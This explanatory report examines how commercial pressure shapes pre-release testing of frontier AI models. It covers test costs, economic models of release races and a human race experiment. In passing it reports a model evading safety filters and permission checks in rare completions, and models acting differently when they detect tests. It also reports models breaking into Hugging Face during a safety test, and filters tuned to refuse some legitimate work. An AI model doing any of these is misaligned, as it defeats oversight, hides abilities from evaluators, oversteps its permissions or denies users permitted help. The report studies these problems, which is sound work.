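# How Commercial Pressure Affects the Testing of AI Systems Before Release

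## What is tested before release and what the tests cost

Pre-release testing means all the checks of an AI system's abilities, faults and safeguards done before people outside the developer can use it. For the most capable systems, called frontier models, these checks range from automated exams to staged attacks and long exercises with human participants. The developer does most of the testing. Outside companies, non-profits and government institutes do the rest, mostly at the developer's invitation.

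Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, investors, customers and rivals' releases on a developer's decisions. It affects testing because testing takes time. A week of extra checks can lose a company a week of sales and perhaps its lead, while much of the harm from an undetected fault falls on other people (economists call this an externality). These incentives suggest that companies test too little, but showing that they do is harder and requires some knowledge of what the tests are and what resources they use.

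### One model, from training to launch

On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted users. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model is more than 200 pages long, which makes the release a convenient example.

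Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic saves versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and tests several of them. It bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and on the trend in results across earlier checkpoints. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them.

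Capability evaluations measure what the system can do, including dangerous things. On two long virology tasks that involve planning every step of acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Safety evaluations measure how the system behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, tried to hijack it with planted instructions, and ran an automated audit for deception and cooperation with misuse. The results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

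Red teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system behave badly. Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the help would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

In a human trial that followed, five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The task is defensive, but it draws on much the same skills as an attack. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closes the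 gap in expertise, at least in this scenario, but five teams provide only weak evidence for that.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI could automate AI research, did an outside evaluation with 10 business days of access. It ran three tasks of its own, but its main evidence was benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and a staff interview, all provided by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, METR (2026) again had 10 business days and ran five tasks. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

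When a test reveals a fault, the developer can train the model further or add safeguards around it. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its claude.ai site improved the handling of harmful requests. It also set its filters for hacking to block more than strictly necessary, which means that some legitimate work is refused. Each repair changes the system, so the developer has to repeat some of the earlier tests.

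The last step is the decision, which Anthropic describes for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of risk. The company also held a 24-hour review before it let staff use an early version widely. It then gave the model only to a few partners, for cyber defence, although its safety policy (the written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs) did not require that restriction.

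Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that do not advance the frontier. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, gave a shorter list of tests for Claude Fable 5 in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026): internal safety evaluations, internal red teaming and external adversarial testing.

### Time, staff, computing power and access

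Testing draws on four resources, and a shortage of each spoils the result in its own way.

Testers with too little calendar time use whatever they have ready. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It could not find one without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

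Staffing affects test results because a model's performance depends on who is questioning it. Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the red teaming of Mythos 5.1, found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out anything useful. A team without the right experts will tend to underestimate what the model can do. A small team will also produce noisy ratings, as the three chemists did.

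Testers can find rare faults only by repeating tests many times, which takes computing power. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. If the true rate were one in 10,000 and each run were independent, a batch of *n* runs would miss the fault with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 1,000 runs. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

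Outside evaluators lack access to models more often than they lack any other resource. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use, and that some get days with a model where they once had weeks. The kind of access also matters, because someone who can test only the version with safeguards may measure its refusals but learn little about what the model can do without them.

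### Weak elicitation and early checkpoints

A capability evaluation can more easily prove that a system has an ability than that it lacks one, because a low score may mean only that the testers used poor methods. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or further training.

The team that runs *HAL*, Princeton University's public leaderboard for AI agents, ran into this when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which measures whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The team first used its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and tasks. It then tested the same model with a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The score rose so much, partly because grading errors were corrected, that the team declared the benchmark solved. If this had been a test of weapons design, with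 the danger threshold between the two scores, the model would have been cleared for release after the first run.

Developers, like outside evaluators, make mistakes in testing. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. On a shorter schedule, it might have finished testing without noticing them.

Models also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and could leave dangerous abilities undetected. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real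 choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Companies know about the elicitation problem, but not all of them promise to address it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve developers' safety policies. Seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities, and nine specify when or how often to run evaluations.

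A sound test result for an earlier version of a model may be wrong for the released one, because training that continues after the test can add abilities and strengthen or weaken refusals. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23 and tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". The model was released on November 9, 47 days later, so METR's observations do not cover any changes made in between.

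Anthropic writes in one place in the Mythos 5.1 card that all the catastrophic-risk evaluations used the final snapshot, and two pages later that several, including the red teaming, used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second account is more specific and presumably right. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version showed somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model, so the red teamers may have tested a weaker assistant than the one that shipped. The company found similar weaknesses in the final version and kept its conclusion, with modestly reduced confidence.

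### What individual tests cost

The best public cost figures are for agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists this figure and many others.

| Test | What the price covers | Price | Source |
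|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general tasks for AI assistants | One run, costliest setup | $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench, 75 machine-learning contests | One attempt at each | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, replication of 20 research papers | One run, with grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
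| The same leaderboard with eight runs of everything | Enough repetition to measure reliability | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |
| Hard cybersecurity test | Information on one unpublished software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 | Axios |

The MLE-Bench and PaperBench prices are based on older OpenAI models. MLE-Bench used 127.5 million input tokens (fragments of text) and 15 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the same number of tokens would cost $1,620, on top of $2,700 for rented processors. Newer agents may well use more tokens.

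Repeating tests is expensive but hard to avoid, because a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. Hugging Face notes that on one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed consistently across eight runs.

Anthropic reports the number of participants and hours in its human trials but gives no dollar figure. The card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers two scenarios, each with 16 participants who had up to 16 hours apiece. The total is up to 512 hours of skilled work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the participants alone would cost about $51,000, excluding the cost of designing the task and grading the reports.

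A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty of them would cost between $1 million and $2 million. One frontier company dismissed the problem, saying its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the company money by putting everyone else at risk. A week before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test.

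Most of these sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Hugging Face puts training at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 exercise would add well under 1 percent. The same test can be more than a university or small non-profit can afford. A large developer, whatever its overall testing budget, has more reason to worry about the profit it loses by releasing later. Economists weigh this loss against the benefit of further testing in their models of release timing.

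### Where the pressure comes from

A rival's launch gives the developer a deadline it did not choose. Releases now come quickly. Anthropic alone issued system cards for at least four new models between June and November 2026, and at that pace a company can lose its lead during a month-long test. Revenue targets follow the developer's own calendar and create the most pressure near the end of a quarter or financial year. Investors look further ahead, and a company that has listed its shares, or is about to, has reason to avoid the bad news of a public delay as well as the lost sales. The pressure from a customer contract is narrower. If the developer has promised a model or feature by a certain day and is late, it may lose that one customer.

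Processors used to repeat a safety test cannot serve paying users or train the next model at the same time, so competition for computing power can reduce testing even if the launch date does not change.

Commercial pressure can also favour testing, because buyers want reliable products. Customers with early access ran their own tests on Fable 5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's announcement. Filters that block harmless requests also annoy paying users, and the company adjusted the filters on Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. But buyers mostly reward a developer for finding faults that would hurt them. A bank will notice if an agent makes errors in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

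### Telling pressure apart from progress

A shorter testing period is by itself only weak evidence of pressure. The software that Kapoor and colleagues built for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading runs across hundreds of virtual machines. Simple question-and-answer benchmarks can also be shortened drastically. In work that Hugging Face cites, researchers used 100 to 200 times less computing power and still ranked models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks can safely be reduced by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, and tests in which the agent must train models of its own can be reduced by almost nothing. Safety testing also needs more than a correct ranking, since a danger threshold depends on the score itself. A developer that halves its time on multiple-choice exams may have lost nothing, but halving the hours in a biology trial does reduce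 the testing.

Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a good score means the resulting virus would be viable. Both reasons are technical and fairly persuasive, but a company that dropped tests to save time could give the same ones.

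Evidence that commercial pressure affected testing has to connect a loss of information with a commercial cause. The loss could be a test that the developer's safety policy required but nobody ran, or a serious finding still unresolved on launch day. The cause is harder to establish from outside. It might appear in internal messages, in testimony from people who took part in the decision, or in a launch date that was moved earlier after a rival's announcement. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar models that one developer tested with the same tools and methods, some released with a competitor close behind and some without.

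## Economic models of release timing and spending on testing

Economic models predict what a developer would do under stated assumptions about profits, rivals and risk. They help researchers decide what evidence to look for, but they cannot show that any particular company cut its testing. Most of them treat testing and other safety work as a single category, so their results may not hold for testing alone.

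### A race with a single winner

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

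A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and suggests two commercial reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first may not be worth much, or the disaster may threaten the wider economy the firm depends on.

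Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

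| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it tells teams when cutting precautions will pay. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by taking more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team only has to worry about the runner-up. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead means few precautions. (At low μ and low enmity, full information can be safer than private information.)

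More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. At μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Greater enmity (*e*) always increases the risk. With five teams and no information about capability, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

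This model leaves out people outside the race. In a disaster, the winner loses everything it would have gained, but it still skimps on safety because losing the race is bad too. Harm to outsiders, which the teams would ignore, would add to the losses in the model.

### Choosing a release date

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, replaces the choice of a safety level with the choice of a date. Two firms start developing at time 0. The quality of a model, *q*(*t*), rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a share *a* of the market, somewhere between one half and all of it, and the other gets 1 − *a*. If they release together, they split the market evenly. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

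profit = exp(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × market share,

where *v* is what customers will pay for a given quality and *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which later profits lose value. Release also does harm *h*(*q*) to society, which falls as quality rises and which the firm ignores.

A firm without rivals keeps developing its product as long as the product's value grows faster than the discount rate *r*. In Qi's example, quality is *q* = 1 − exp(−*t*), value is *v* = *q*, and *r* = 0.1. The lone firm releases at *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40 (the unit of time is arbitrary), when quality has reached 0.91. Its discounted profit, before it is multiplied by market share, is 0.715.

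Now add a rival. Whoever goes second has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40 and earns (1 − *a*) × 0.715. The first release comes at the moment when leading becomes as profitable as following:

*a* × exp(−0.1*t*) × (1 − exp(−*t*)) = (1 − *a*) × 0.715.

Each firm would rather release second before this point and first after it, so neither can safely wait any longer. Solving the condition for different market shares gives the table below, which assumes that harm is (1 − *q*)², as in Qi's example.

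| First firm's market share | First release | Quality at release | Harm at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

A split of 55 to 45 is enough to cut the leader's development time by more than half. Adding rivals shortens it further, because they divide the followers' share. With three firms and a first-mover share of 0.60, each follower gets 0.20 and the first release moves from 0.72 to 0.28. This assumes that newcomers take nothing from the leader's share, which is questionable.

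Qi also calculates the best release date for society, giving the harm the same weight as customers' benefits. That date is 2.64, only slightly later than the lone firm's 2.40, and it moves only to about 3.29 even if the harm counts ten times as much. In this example, rivalry brings release forward much more than the firms' indifference to outsiders does. This result depends on the assumptions that the lone firm wants a good product for its own reasons and that a good product is by definition safe.

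### Problems with the release game

Qi labels the paper "preliminary and incomplete". Its main weakness is its assumption about quality, a single quantity that stands for everything that happens before release. Qi counts more computing power for training, training on human feedback and red teaming as ways to raise quality, and assumes that harm always falls as quality rises. But more training can also make a model more dangerous, as the virology scores of Mythos 5.1 suggest. In the game, a firm that waits automatically gets a safer product, whereas a real firm could spend that time making its model more capable without testing it any more. The game therefore explains early release better than it explains weak testing.

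Qi's claim that both firms release at the same time also contradicts the condition above, under which the second firm waits until 2.40. Two firms that release together get half the market each, and either could get the larger share by releasing a moment earlier. Qi's own proof shows that a simultaneous release before 2.40 cannot be an equilibrium.

The slip affects the paper's policy figures, which use a first-mover share of 0.70 and a first release at 0.38. Qi's measure of welfare is the total benefit to customers minus the harm, and it comes to −0.59 for the unregulated outcome. If the second firm waits until 2.40, the same formula gives about +0.06. The race still lowers welfare, but the gap between the unregulated outcome and the ideal one is roughly half what the paper reports.

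### Minimum standards and waiting periods

Qi claims that minimum standards help while fixed waiting periods backfire. A minimum standard forbids release below a set quality. In the example, the best standard is about 0.93, which both firms reach at time 2.64. By then even a lone firm would have no reason to wait longer, so both release as soon as the rule allows and neither can gain by rushing. A tax equal to the harm does less, delaying the first release only from time 0.38 to 0.78, because it leaves the reward for being first in place.

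Weak standards are less reliable than Qi suggests. Half the market at date 0.70 is worth more to a firm (0.235) than 30 percent of the market at date 2.40 (0.215). If a rule permits release at 0.70, the second firm therefore stops waiting and both firms release then. Welfare is about 0.01, slightly lower than with no rule. A standard that sets a ceiling on dangerous abilities also gives firms an incentive to run tests that fail to bring those abilities out.

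Qi assumes that a waiting period requires a firm to announce that its model is ready and then leave it unchanged for a fixed time before release. Qi predicts that firms would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so they would release on the same day as before, with a worse product. If the wait were half the original development time, quality at release would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

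This result depends on development stopping during the waiting period, as Qi concedes in a remark. If the firms can keep working, they lose nothing by announcing early. They can announce on the first day, and the first release comes at 0.38 or at the end of the waiting period, whichever is later. The waiting period therefore affects the first release only if it ends after 0.38, in which case it works like a minimum standard. METR's test of an early Mythos 5.2 snapshot suggests that developers do not always freeze a model while outsiders examine it.

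Even if models are frozen during the wait, Qi's equations do not imply that the wait makes them worse. The wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same factor, exp(−*r* × wait), which cancels out of the condition for the first announcement, so neither firm has a new reason to hurry. They announce when they would otherwise have released, and the same product arrives later. In this game, the delay has no benefit unless reviewers use it to find and stop bad models.

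### When the danger is shared

Three economic models from 2026 deal with catastrophes that would also hurt the developers. They focus on the speed of development more than on pre-release testing, but the trade-off between speed and care is similar.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

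In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to make the race safer. In a crowded market, a larger budget is not evidence of better testing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify such a race. In its model, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Reaching the end point earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize,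 but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

A lab in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own fraction of the danger it creates. The second is the pull of the prize. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent together. A common rule that binds all three labs would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

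Gan assumes that the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets κ so that the racing labs reproduce the assumed speed. Only the results for the common rule are outputs of the model. Under that rule, the labs take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. The prize accounts on average for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but for 44 percent if the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent.

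In one of Gan's experiments, every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, and the racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when labs spend the same share on safety under a common rule on speed. A mandate for more testing might be weakened in the same way if developers make up the time elsewhere. However, the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model omits the revenue and launch dates that put pressure on real testing.

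The models differ on whether one careful firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and her co-authors find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. When one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety gain that a rule covering all the labs would bring.

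Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that firms can hold back without a rule. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Holding back together is more profitable than racing together once the effective risk per year exceeds the profit growth they give up. If profits would grow by 50 percent a year in a race and 30 percent at the slower pace, the risk has to exceed 20 percent a year. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and can settle into either pattern in between.

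Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that can conceal a new system for some months can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy was safer. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can never react, so they can use information only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game seems more realistic for companies that release several models a year.

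### What makes a firm test more

A firm may skip testing that is worthwhile for society if others would bear much of the damage from an accident. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, and one more week of testing would make it one percentage point less likely. That week would prevent $10 million of expected damage. If the delay costs the firm $4 million in profit, the extra testing is worthwhile for society, leaving aside what users lose by waiting. But the firm will test for another week only if it expects to bear more than 40 percent of the damage. If outsiders would bear 80 percent, the extra week would save the firm $2 million in expected damage and cost it $4 million in profit, so it would release without the extra testing.

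The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the incentive to spend on testing is weakest where harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Its example is intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent. Much of the harm is an externality because it falls on the victim rather than the developer.

Liability makes the firm pay a larger share of the damage. It works best when the injured person can show which system caused the harm and the firm has the money to pay. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, however strict the law. Fear of a shared disaster does not give firms the same incentive to be careful. Tan models the race between the United States and China in *The Suicide Region* and finds that the prospect of shared ruin does not affect either side's choice, because holding back does not protect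 a side from the other's mistake. Liability falls only on whoever caused the harm, so a careful firm does save money by holding back.

Reputational damage can penalize a company without a court case, but only if customers notice the failure, blame the right company and are able to leave. These conditions often aren't met when failures are rare or harm people who aren't customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines both forces together with the role of buyers. In its setup, one developer supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the fines or loss of reputation. The developer first spends on safety and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then add their own safety training before competing for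 customers. Tsoy counts data collection, red teaming and further training as safety spending, so testing is only one part of it.

The accident cost per unit of output is *b*/*x*^β, where *x* is the amount of safety data, *b* the cost at the starting level and β the rate at which accidents fall as data increase. An agency that pays for its own safety work wants a total of

*x* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

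where *A* measures how strongly its profits depend on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of data. Larger fines or a worse loss of reputation raise *b* and therefore spending, but less than proportionally. If β = 1, doubling *b* raises the desired amount by 41 percent.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Commercial pressure therefore favours care, which is the opposite of the Oxford result. The results differ because the models differ in who pays for mistakes. Stronger competition does not always lead to more care, however, because it also reduces the profits that make safety spending worthwhile.

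In Tsoy's basic version, the developer suffers no accidents of its own but can charge more for a safer model. It may still spend too little on safety, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The agencies would all gain from paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Fixed subscription fees leave the developer with more of the benefit than per-token fees do, so they lead to more safety spending.

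Tsoy's findings on liability are less encouraging than the simple calculation above. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, which rise to cover it. New liability raises safety spending if that spending can prevent most accidents. If many accidents would happen anyway, spending can fall, because the added cost mainly makes the business less profitable. Fees can adjust for liability because the developer and the agencies have contracts with each other. Someone harmed by a stranger's misuse of the model has no contract with either, so the fees don't reflect that harm unless a law makes the developer or an agency liable for it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators can enforce safety rules perfectly.

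An insurer could charge developers more if they test less, so that they face their share of the expected damage before an accident happens. The insurer would need access to the tests and the freedom to refuse cover. Without these conditions, insurance can make a firm less careful, because someone else pays for the accident. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company, police one another through it and agree on minimum standards. Liability insurance covers only what a firm legally owes, so it would do little about damage for which no court holds the firm responsible.

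### Predictions that evidence could check

Qi's most prominent prediction is that rivals release at nearly the same time. As evidence, Qi says that four leading models came out "within six days" in November 2025, but the dates given in the paper run from November 12 to 24. More importantly, Qi's own condition implies staggered releases, so a cluster would not support that condition. Qi also predicts shorter gaps between releases, but faster technology alone could explain those.

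Data on testing itself would be more useful for checking these models. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a developer with a comfortable lead should test for longer than one with a rival close behind when everyone knows where the others stand. When abilities are secret, the developers that believe they are behind should cut testing the most. Qi's game also implies that release should come earlier where customers find it hard to switch, because being first is then worth more.

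The models differ on what happens when a new competitor enters. Qi's game implies earlier release, and Bueno de Mesquita and her co-authors expect a shift from safety to speed when existing resources are split among more firms. In Tsoy's model, the effect on agencies has no single direction. One way to reconcile these results is to compare different tests within the same release. A company under pressure would be expected to keep the tests for faults that its buyers would notice and cut those for harm to third parties. All the tests share a launch date, so differences in release timing would not confuse the comparison. But some tests are easier to automate, so comparing only the hours spent on each would be misleading.

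The theories disagree more sharply about disclosure. If developers had to reveal the abilities of their unreleased models, the Oxford model suggests they could take more risks, while Fudenberg and Koh would expect more restraint. Evidence that developers keep improving a model after they submit it would refute the first step of Qi's argument that waiting periods backfire. New liability should lead developers to test longer for harms that a court can trace to a particular model, but change the rest of their testing little.

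## Experiments and statistical studies of competition and care

The economic models assume that people take fewer precautions when a rival might beat them. Researchers cannot randomly assign AI companies to compete or not, so they have looked for this effect among paid volunteers and in other industries. The volunteers played a simplified AI race for small stakes. The other industries resemble AI development less closely, but their records cover many real decisions and often show what went wrong afterwards.

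### A race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more play money immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

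The drawback of unsafe moves was the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The rules imply these average earnings in a race of nine rounds:

| The player's moves | The rival's moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
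|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, the rest safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe once, then unsafe | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Although the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can beat a rival who always plays safe by making one unsafe move in nine rounds, which carries a 10 percent chance of a setback. The last row shows that a player who stays half a step behind can make unsafe moves without risking a setback, because losers never suffer one. The rules therefore give players who are behind a reason to play unsafe.

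Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent maximum risk than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in the 60 percent group chose the unsafe move 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

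The researchers added the 10 percent group after early results led them to revise their model of the game. The revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and players in this group did choose the unsafe move more often, 64 percent of the time. But this group played months after the others and came from different places. Its players were 69 percent South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

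### What the exploratory results can bear

After both hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's behavior. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this kind of reaction.

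The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out the player's first move. By contrast, the estimates suggest that players whose own last move had been unsafe were slightly more likely to play unsafe again the further ahead they were.

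Even the response to the opponent is weaker, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), in the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered. That analysis allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, which removes some of the false appearance of copying that arises when two reckless people are paired.

Exploratory results are weaker evidence than preregistered ones because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data could have chosen many others. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The response to the opponent is hard to dismiss as chance, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002 in the fullest versions of the main analysis, but the effect of position is much easier to explain that way. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves call these findings exploratory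 and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

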